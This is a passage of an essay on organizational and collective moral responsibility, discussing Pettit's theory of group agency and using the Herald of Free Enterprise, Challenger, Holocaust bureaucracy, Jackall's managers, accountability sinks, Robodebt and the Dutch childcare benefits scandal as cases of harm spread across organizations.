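How much these results matter depends on which test for responsibility is used. The river example has no gap by Braham and van Hees's standard, because each factory could have made sure it did not contribute to the death of the fish. The board in the clemency case likewise made the execution certain when it could have voted for mercy. The strict test is more useful for identifying who could have stopped a harm than for deciding who deserves blame.

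The assumption about knowledge matters more in practice. The captain of the Herald acted after the seaman and could have kept the ship in port. But the bridge had no light to show whether the doors were closed, so he did not know that they were open. The managers who declined to install one had a role rather like factory A's. If they had installed it, a captain who sailed with the doors open would clearly have been responsible.

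### Pettit's argument that organizations can deserve blame

All these models concern the responsibility of individuals. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit asks instead whether the organization itself can be responsible, and sets three conditions. The agent must face a choice between options that differ morally (value relevance), be able to judge which is better (value judgment), and be able to act on that judgment (value sensitivity). The last two roughly correspond to the usual conditions of knowledge and control.

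A ferry company easily meets the first condition, since it can choose between spending money on a warning light and risking its passengers' lives. It meets the second if its members can raise moral questions and settle them through its procedures. A board can consider whether a practice is safe enough, just as the three employees considered whether a danger was serious. The discursive dilemma shows that the board can reach an answer that none of its members holds.

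The third condition is harder, because an organization acts only through people. If the seaman controls whether the doors close, it is not obvious what the company still controls. Pettit compares this to water boiling in a sealed flask until the flask cracks. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling also explains the crack, because it made it almost certain that some molecule would break it. Similarly, a particular employee performs an act, but the organization can arrange matters so that someone almost certainly will. Both then have some control over what happens.

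The analogy explains how there can be causes at two levels, but it does not establish responsibility, since boiling water is not responsible for what it causes. Pettit's argument also requires that the organization's judgments shape the arrangement, so that different judgments would have led to a different arrangement. He points out that a person's mind also consists of many systems, with no central system giving orders. If people can be responsible despite this, the lack of a single mind does not rule out a company's responsibility.

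Peter French, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the way companies assign authority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, French holds that every corporation has a decision structure, which consists of a chart of its positions and levels and a set of rules for distinguishing the corporation's own decisions from those that belong only to the people who hold the positions. French first called corporations moral persons, with the same rights and duties as people, but later preferred the weaker term "moral actors".

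Joel Feinberg gives an example of a fault that seems to belong to a group. Two members of a philosophy department agree to supervise a student's dissertation and then leave, and nobody else is willing to read it. None of the remaining members had made a promise to the student, but the department had, and it had no procedure for keeping that promise when people left.

Pettit thinks individuals can still be blamed when the organization is. He distinguishes three roles. Designers set up the organization, and his later work also counts those who keep it going as designers. Enactors carry out the organization's acts. Members belong to the group in whose name the enactors act. The same person can have all three roles and be responsible for something different in each. In the ferry case, the people who set up the company's safety procedures are responsible as designers, and the seaman and captain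 are responsible as enactors. The company is responsible for running its ships in a way that made such an accident likely, and its members share that responsibility equally.

This puts Pettit at odds with Thompson, who objected to judging an official who protested a policy in the same way as the one who wrote it. Pettit would judge the two differently as enactors, but he thinks both share in the group's responsibility if both are members. He makes an exception for people who are more like hired hands, with no possible influence on what the group does. He suggests that even a junior seaman may not fit this exception, because the deckhands could perhaps have warned managers or raised safety at a union meeting.

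### Does a great harm show that someone deserves more blame?

Critics deny that a shortfall in individual blame is a reason to blame the organization, because a large harm does not prove that there is blame left to assign. If every employee had acted reasonably and the company's procedures had also been reasonable, the ferry's sinking would have been a terrible accident for which no one was guilty, despite the 193 deaths. The critics are right that the size of a harm does not establish blame, but the inquiry found a fault in how the company worked, which is better evidence for blaming it than the number of deaths.

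Pettit also has an argument that applies to harm of any size. If nobody blames organizations, people can organize their work so that everyone has an excuse, and then do harm without risking blame. Treating the organization as responsible gives its members a reason to set up safeguards. He compares this to the way parents treat children as responsible partly to help them become responsible. He would even treat organizations that do not yet meet his three conditions as responsible, if they could come to meet them.

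One reply is that the individuals who set up such an arrangement are to blame, as guilty designers if they did it deliberately, and perhaps for negligence if they failed to notice its effects. Pettit answers that designers can have excuses too. They may have inherited the arrangement, or joined reluctantly for lack of a better option. This seems correct for old and large organizations, whose procedures few current members chose. But as an argument about incentives, Pettit's answer supports penalties, which Thompson also accepts, more clearly than blame.

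### Can an organization respond to moral reasons?

Another objection is that organizations are not sensitive to moral values. The philosopher John Ladd argued that formal organizations can only calculate how to reach their goals, and compared them to a computer or a complex machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that they can include moral rules among the limits on their actions, but thought this merely reflects convention. On this view, a ferry company might install a warning light because accidents are expensive, but not because passengers' lives matter. It would be acting out of prudence, which is not enough for moral responsibility.

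The right action is often also the profitable one, so good conduct alone cannot settle whether a corporation is a moral agent. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points to the cases where the two differ, which are also where business ethics matters most. It cites evidence collected by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg that the most profitable corporations put the least emphasis on social responsibility. This is a problem for the claim that morality always pays. It does not show that corporations cannot act morally at the expense of profit, since those that emphasize social responsibility and earn less may be doing so.

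Pettit's reply rests on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, an organization responds to moral reasons in the relevant sense if its procedures let members raise a moral consideration and it then changes its conduct even when this is costly. *Corporate Moral Credit* takes a broadly similar approach to praise, asking when a company's motives are good enough for it to deserve credit for doing the right thing.

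The Encyclopedia adds that real organizations follow rules less strictly than Ladd supposed, and that many people also fall short of his standard of moral autonomy. People who behave well only from fear of punishment still deserve blame when they behave badly, because they could have cared about more than punishment. So a critic has to show that an organization *cannot* respond to moral reasons, not just that it usually doesn't.

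Some organizations might fail this test. A company would not meet Pettit's third condition if its rules required managers to ignore anything that did not affect profit, and nobody inside could change those rules. The people who designed it that way would then be the obvious ones to blame. Most companies have no such rules, but a company that punishes anyone who raises a costly safety concern may come close.

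In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen took the machine comparison further by imagining a corporation that replaces all its staff, including managers, with computers and carries on much as before. Christian List, who has written with Pettit on group agency, later extended the theory to AI systems.

### Who bears the punishment

A company cannot go to prison, and if a court fines it, people bear the cost. After the ferry disaster, a fine might have cost shareholders money, employees a pay rise, or later passengers higher fares. Critics argue that if those people deserve to bear the cost, they are responsible as individuals and blaming the company is redundant, while if they don't deserve it, punishing the company is unfair.

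Pettit replies that membership is enough to make the burden on members fair, provided that it brings some influence over what the group does. A flat owner in a building run by its residents may never attend a meeting, but could have objected to the committee's plans. Even an owner who had a good excuse for joining and did nothing wrong as an enactor may share in the group's responsibility. Pettit also thinks that public condemnation can be punishment enough for a company. French proposed that courts order companies to publicize their own wrongdoing, which he called the Hester Prynne sanction, after the heroine of *The Scarlet Letter*. Virginia Held agrees that corporations can be responsible, but doubts that this would work because she does not think corporations can feel shame.

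Pettit's answer is convincing for members with influence, such as a large shareholder who could have demanded better safety procedures. It is much weaker for a small shareholder whose vote could not change anything, and it does not apply to passengers, who are not members. Punishing an individual can also hurt innocent people, as when a prisoner's children lose a parent's income, and courts do not usually treat that as a reason not to punish. But the children share none of the guilt, whereas Pettit holds that every member shares equally in the group's responsibility.

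Compensation raises fewer difficulties. Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist who thinks only individuals can be morally responsible, would still make a corporation pay when its victims need compensation or when it has no member a court could punish.

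## How following the rules produces harm that nobody chose

The company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise was sloppy at every level, but organizations can also do harm when their members carefully follow demanding procedures. Sociologists and political theorists have described several ways this happens, all of which can leave people feeling that the outcome was not their doing. That feeling excuses them only if they lacked control over the outcome or lacked knowledge they couldn't have been expected to have.

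### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments, helped lift the shuttle. Each joint between segments contained two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. On that flight, a joint in the right booster failed to seal.

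The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the joint's history. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977, a pressure test showed the joint opening when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised Thiokol, objected to the design, but NASA kept it with modifications. The shuttle then began returning from flights with damaged rings.

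| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
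| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a backup ring | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded its backup | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last |
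| August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history to NASA headquarters | Concluded that flying was safe while work on a solution continued |

One safety check probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested the joints by forcing air into them, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organizations knew about the holes but accepted the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

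The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard for the next flight. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that she had first chosen the case as an example of organizational misconduct, because the Commission reported that managers broke rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that the three most controversial violations she had examined were not violations.

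For example, the Commission's members assumed that waiving the launch constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that managers could issue after an extra review if the engineering analysis supported an exception. Feynman was also astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because a 1981 NASA procedure required engineers to decide whether the risks that remained after all precautions were acceptable.

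In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes five steps that NASA repeated. Engineers found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analysed it, officially accepted the risk, and launched. If the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Managers did not force it on the engineers. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier ones.

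Vaughan gives three reasons why the sequence continued. Successful launches created a shared belief that the damage was tolerable. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule made compromises between cost, speed and safety seem normal, to engineers as well as managers. And NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was, which she calls structural secrecy. In the lowest review before a flight, engineers might argue all day over thick packets of charts, but the top review covered two pages in ten minutes. After the cold launch of January 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis that listed temperature as a concern was reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention it.

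Structural secrecy kept knowledge mainly from senior officials. The people who worked on the joint knew about the damage but misjudged the danger. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that some warnings were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it, and others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Later, the warnings became so frequent that they seemed routine.

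This makes the mistake understandable, but it may still have been negligent. The Commission found that only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage to the rings, compared with all four at 63°F or below. NASA and Thiokol had these figures but never made the comparison. They also had clear evidence that their calculations were unreliable, since the erosion of 0.171 inches was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why this had not made them doubt the similar analysis for the joints between segments. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Ignorance would not excuse them if they should have known.

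Vaughan's claim that everyone followed the rules is also too strong. The Commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan does correct the record on a 1977 memo, whose author wrote that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, not that the design itself was. But Thiokol considered the design adequate, and in 1979 the same engineer drafted a second memo calling that view "completely unacceptable".

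### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

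Thiokol's team left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, had told the center's director about Thiokol's concerns but decided not to raise them with the managers of the whole shuttle program, one level above Marshall. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials responsible for the launch would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

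The people involved therefore have different excuses. The most senior officials did not know about that night's objections. Boisjoly and Thompson had that knowledge but no authority to stop the launch. The managers between them had heard the objections and could have stopped or delayed the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that its motors were ready to fly, but that night it had ended up trying to prove that they would fail. He added, "I should have detected that, but I did not."

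Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, accuses Vaughan of excusing these managers. She wrote in her book that the decision was unlikely to have been different, given the cultures everyone belonged to. Allinson replies that this treats responsible professionals as parts of a machine. He thinks it makes no difference that managers had no formal duty to report the dispute, because seven lives were at stake. He also objects that nobody told the crew about the danger, and argues that whoever proposes a launch should have to show that it is safe, since no one can prove beforehand that it will fail.

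Allinson is right about the burden of proof and about the limits of following rules as a defence. But he is too quick to treat an explanation as an excuse. A decision can be predictable even though the person who makes it has the power to decide otherwise, and Vaughan herself writes in *System Effects* that the accident might have been prevented. Her account falls short in calling the launch a mistake rather than misconduct, because that does not settle whether the mistake was culpable.

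Her case for looking beyond individuals is stronger. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or retired early. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating strikes by insulating foam as acceptable, much as it had treated erosion. Whether or not the managers deserved blame, replacing them had not removed the conditions in which they made their decisions.

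### Distance and divided labour

The engineers at NASA thought constantly about safety, but in *Modernity and the Holocaust*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) describes organizations in which people stop asking moral questions about their work. He argues that the Holocaust depended on the ordinary methods of modern administration and so was not a relapse into barbarism. The scholar Kurzweil (1991) quotes his claim that the Final Solution was "generated by bureaucracy true to its form and purpose."

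Bauman identifies two effects of dividing labour. In a hierarchy, those who give orders rarely see the results, and those who follow orders can regard what they do as someone else's decision. When people also specialize, each task seems harmless and could serve many purposes. A worker in a chemical plant may make one ingredient of napalm without thinking about the children it burns. People then judge themselves by how well they do the task, which Bauman calls replacing moral responsibility with technical responsibility. Administrative language makes this easier by describing people as quantities. The historian Raul Hilberg found that the German railways billed the SS for deportation trains at a group rate, with children at half fare.

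Bauman supports his view with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65% continued to the maximum when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When someone else gave the shocks and the volunteers only helped with the procedure, 37 out of 40 stayed until the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, nobody reached the maximum. Bauman concludes that people are more likely to act on their consciences when authorities openly disagree.

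Distance from the harm mostly removed only people's feeling of responsibility. Milgram's volunteers were still responsible, because they could stop and believed they were helping to hurt someone. The same is true of a railway clerk who knew where the trains were going. Division of labour can also keep people from knowing what they are contributing to. A chemical worker who has no idea what the product is for may have a valid excuse.

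### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt was concerned with the people who suffer under such a system and want to know whom to hold responsible. In *On Violence* (1970), she describes bureaucracy as rule by an intricate system of offices in which no person or group can be held responsible. She calls this "rule by Nobody" and considers it the most tyrannical form of government, if tyranny means government that does not have to account for itself.

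Arendt's phrase describes a lack of accountability. Officials can still have control and knowledge, as she recognized. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps and claimed in court that he had merely followed orders. She saw in him a "banality of evil", by which she meant that he did not think about what he was doing. But she rejected his defence and agreed that he should hang. In a later lecture, she said that a court should ask a defendant who claims to have been a cog why he became or remained one.

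Historians have since found much more conviction among such men than Arendt saw in Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* studies the interviews he gave in Argentina before his capture, most of which Arendt had not seen. In them he boasted that he had not merely received orders, and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. Yaacov Lozowick's *Hitler's Bureaucrats* examines Eichmann's colleagues and concludes that they, too, knew what they were doing and believed in it.

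Other killers met their victims face to face. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* describes a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews near the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Beforehand, the commander offered to excuse men who did not feel able to take part. About a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once, and he did not punish them. Browning emphasizes conformity more than zeal, but these men had both control and knowledge. Menschenfreund (2010), in *The Holocaust and the Trial of Modernity*, criticizes thinkers who treat the Final Solution as a byproduct of Western rationality.

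This evidence makes Eichmann a poor example of a thoughtless functionary and leaves no responsibility gap in his case. It does not refute Bauman's account of the many clerks and suppliers men like Eichmann relied on. Zealots may even need people who will do their part without sharing their zeal.

### Du Gay's defence of bureaucratic ethics

The British sociologist Paul du Gay objects to the idea that bureaucracy replaces morality with technique. *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) draws on Weber to argue that holding an office has its own ethics. A good official sets aside personal enthusiasms, follows proper procedure, and treats claimants the same way regardless of any personal opinion of their religion or politics. Du Gay regards this as a moral achievement because it protects people from officials who would use public power to serve their own convictions.

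On this view, Bauman is wrong to suppose that people become more moral when they act on their own impulses. A caseworker free to follow conscience might help a claimant whose form was delayed in the post room, then refuse another for seeming lazy. Du Gay also denies that the Nazi state was a bureaucracy in Weber's sense, since it demanded personal loyalty to Hitler. Weber's bureaucracy appoints officials for their training, but in April 1933 the Nazi regime passed a law to dismiss civil servants who were Jewish or considered politically unreliable.

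Du Gay argues persuasively that personal discretion is dangerous, but impartial procedure can also serve an unjust law. German finance offices used published regulations to confiscate the property of deported Jews. Weber's official would have objected, then complied if the minister insisted, and the minister would have borne the responsibility. This arrangement gives officials a reason to obey in ordinary cases, but they still know what they are doing and have control over it, so the arrangement cannot excuse them when the order is plainly wrong.

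### How managers avoid blame

The American sociologist Robert Jackall found that corporate managers often lack the impersonal ethics that du Gay admires. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), he interviewed 143 managers, mainly at a chemical company and a textile company. They worked in formal hierarchies, but their careers depended heavily on personal loyalty to their bosses. Jackall found that bosses set general goals and left subordinates to work out how to meet them, so a boss could share the praise for a good result and blame the subordinate for a bad one.

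Jackall gives the example of a plant that made coke, a fuel for steelmaking. In 1975, its main battery of ovens was weakening, and managers had to decide whether to spend $6 million to restore it. The chief executive had told everyone to postpone unnecessary spending, so they paid for small repairs instead. The battery collapsed in 1979, and the company broke a contract with a steel producer and violated pollution rules. The total cost was more than $100 million.

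The managers' choice had been sensible for their careers. Spending the money in 1975 would have meant defying the chief executive over a failure that might not happen for years. By then, a successful manager could expect to have moved to another post. Jackall's interviewees called this outrunning one's mistakes. Blame tended to fall on whoever was in charge when the failure came to light.

The managers of 1975 are still responsible, because they knew about the problem and could at least have pressed for the money. Their successors might have a much better excuse if they inherited ovens that no one could save. Thompson would not accept ignorance as an excuse from bosses who deliberately avoid details. Jackall studied only a few American companies and relied mostly on what managers told him, but his work shows that organizations can blame the wrong person even when it is fairly easy to work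 out who deserves it.

### Accountability sinks

In Jackall's companies, a subordinate might take the blame for a boss's decision. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British economist Dan Davies describes arrangements he calls accountability sinks, in which a decision seems to come from a process and nobody has to answer for it. In one example, an airline gives a passenger's seat to someone with a higher loyalty status. The gate attendant who delivers the news did not make the rule and cannot change it. The passenger can shout at the attendant or leave angry, but either way the managers who chose the policy don't hear about it.

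Working Library's essay *Accountability sinks* quotes Dan Davies's condition for an accountability sink to work: "it has to break a link" between the person affected by a decision and the operation of the system. In the essay's example, a hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff to save money. When a guest's room isn't ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and has no way to tell the executive what the cuts have done.

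A sink takes real control away from the person who deals with the public. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, so the attendant is not to blame for the policy. The attendant may still owe the passenger an explanation and ordinary courtesy. The attendant usually isn't officially blamed either, unlike the operator in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The managers still control the policy but no longer know what it does to people. If they designed the system to keep complaints away, or never asked where complaints went, their ignorance doesn't excuse them.

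Organizations sometimes rely on their staff to break the rules in an emergency without telling them so. In 1999, a shipment of 440 ground squirrels reached Schiphol airport in Amsterdam without the right import papers. The government ordered the airline KLM to destroy the animals, and KLM's workers put them into an industrial shredder. The airline later called this an assessment mistake by its employees. The online essay *Accountability sinks* reprints a passage in which Davies replies that it is unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99% of the time and then act independently on the hundredth occasion.

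The workers had some control, since they could have refused, and they knew exactly what they were doing, so Davies's point reduces their blame but does not remove it. His point also exposes a weakness in du Gay's defence. An office that trains people to set aside their own judgment cannot count on that judgment when a rule produces something grotesque, so it needs to tell them when to stop and give them someone to call with the power to make an exception.

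The caseworker at the benefits office could not reach any such person. A manager who takes away caseworkers' discretion, whether to ensure equal treatment or to save money, may create a sink without intending to or noticing. Governments and companies have since built similar arrangements into software. The best-known cases include Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the British Post Office's Horizon system.

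## Three failures of automated administration and who answered for them

When software takes over a caseworker's decisions, the caseworker's discretion passes to the people who design the system. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) drew this conclusion from two Dutch agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines.

The officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. In 1986, a new law set out the assessment in detail, and data-entry clerks replaced the officials. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, and the agency's staff turned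 to designing systems and linking them to other agencies' systems. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

Bovens and Zouridis thought automation removed much of the arbitrariness that people had feared from officials, since software, unlike an official, can't look out of the window to see whether an applicant came by car. But designers still had to interpret vague terms in the law and turn them into code, and a court rejected the student-grant agency's version of the rules on travel expenses. The new systems were also rigid. A prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing, but after a 1990 reform the law no longer allowed it. Bovens and Zouridis asked who the designers were accountable to.

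Three later scandals help answer that question. In Australia, software calculated debts that people did not owe. In the Netherlands, software helped officials choose which families to investigate. In Britain, software kept the accounts that the Post Office used to prosecute the people who ran its branches.

### Robodebt

Australians who receive unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and ask employers for details before raising a debt.

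The government replaced these reviews with a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which it expected to provide most of A$1.7 billion in savings over five years. The department told recipients to explain any discrepancy themselves. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the average. A Royal Commission later investigated the scheme, and the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from its report.

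Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the second half. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
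| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Correct benefit, from actual income | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit calculated from the average | None claimed | A$50 |

Mia earned A$26,000 in the year, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving A$50. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. A 10% penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee", raises the supposed debt to A$6,435, although Mia owes nothing.

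Averaging would have given the right answer if Mia had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do casual work, so their pay often varies. Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, compared the method to using a yearly average to assume that the same amount of rain falls every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

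From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Some had moved house and first heard of the debt from a collector. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online, which made the scheme an accountability sink. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides. It also describes a mother who had just finished maternity leave when the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account, even though she had agreed to a payment plan.

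Officials had known about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

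The scheme continued after it became a public scandal in December 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and he reported that the scheme followed the law. An appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the cases of the people who had won these rulings, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft.

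Two people then sued the government in the Federal Court. In November 2019, as it settled the second case, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in 2020, and in September 2025 agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report included a sealed chapter naming people it wanted other bodies to investigate. The Commission referred public servants for conduct inquiries only if they could still be disciplined, so departments and the responsible minister had to refer former staff separately. Parliament also had to change the law in August 2024 to confirm that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former heads of departments.

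In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each headed the Department of Human Services. Campbell had failed to get legal advice about the scheme in 2017, and had restarted averaging that August when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be wrong. Leon had told the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Neither could be punished, because both had left. The Commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for four serving officials, but one of them retired before the penalty took effect.

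The Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, gave several reasons for keeping the other ten anonymous. If named, for example, former officials might lose their current jobs even if their conduct would not have justified dismissal, and people might cooperate less in future inquiries. These concerns are reasonable in an ordinary disciplinary case, but here the public could not tell whether the people punished were those who had contributed most to the harm.

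The National Anti-Corruption Commission was slower. It received six names in July 2023 and announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate. Its reason, as summarized in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025), was that an investigation would add no value in the public interest. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the Commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The Commission reconsidered and began an investigation in April 2025.

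The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finally identified all six and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because it had obtained key admissions in a form that a criminal court could not use as evidence.

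It cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and Morrison. According to Canberra Daily, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to see that the advice was misleading. That would excuse him if he could not have been expected to notice. But he had signed a document stating that the scheme needed legislation, so he had some reason to ask why legislation was no longer needed.

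Someone cleared of corruption can still be to blame, as Campbell's case shows. The Public Service Commission had already found her careless, and people can be culpable for not knowing something through carelessness, even if they aren't corrupt. De Brouwer made the same point about officials generally: "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it."

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case began with a severe rule that people applied largely by hand. The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years, the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the parents could prove only €900 of their €1,000 share. The authority could demand all €9,000 back, although the shortfall was only €100.

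Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a fraud involving Bulgarian migrants came to light in 2013. The authority began to investigate childminding agencies it suspected of fraud, and treated their customers as suspects too. In 2014, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Many were not told what they had done wrong. When parents sent in documents, officials often rejected them without explaining what was missing. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

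Software had a different part in the scandal, which was to select applications for officials to examine. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, based on patterns in earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority did not need nationality to assess the risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no information about why the score was high.

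The model directed suspicion unfairly at some applicants, but it did not itself stop anyone's benefit or set the amount to repay. Investigators chose the Eindhoven families because of their childminding agency, not their scores. The all-or-nothing rule then turned small errors into ruinous debts. Removing the model would have made the selection fairer but left that rule in place. Some families lost their homes or jobs, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, though it is uncertain how often the debts contributed.

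In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of the Eindhoven families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, had written a memo to her superiors that March saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed the authority to reduce a claim in proportion to the error.

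In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticized ministers and the tax authority, but also the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict legislation. In 2024, a second parliamentary committee examined the wider policy against fraud in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") and again found failures in all three branches of government.

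Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Eric Wiebes, a former junior finance minister, left politics immediately, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But most ministers stayed on as caretakers until a new government took office, again led by Mark Rutte.

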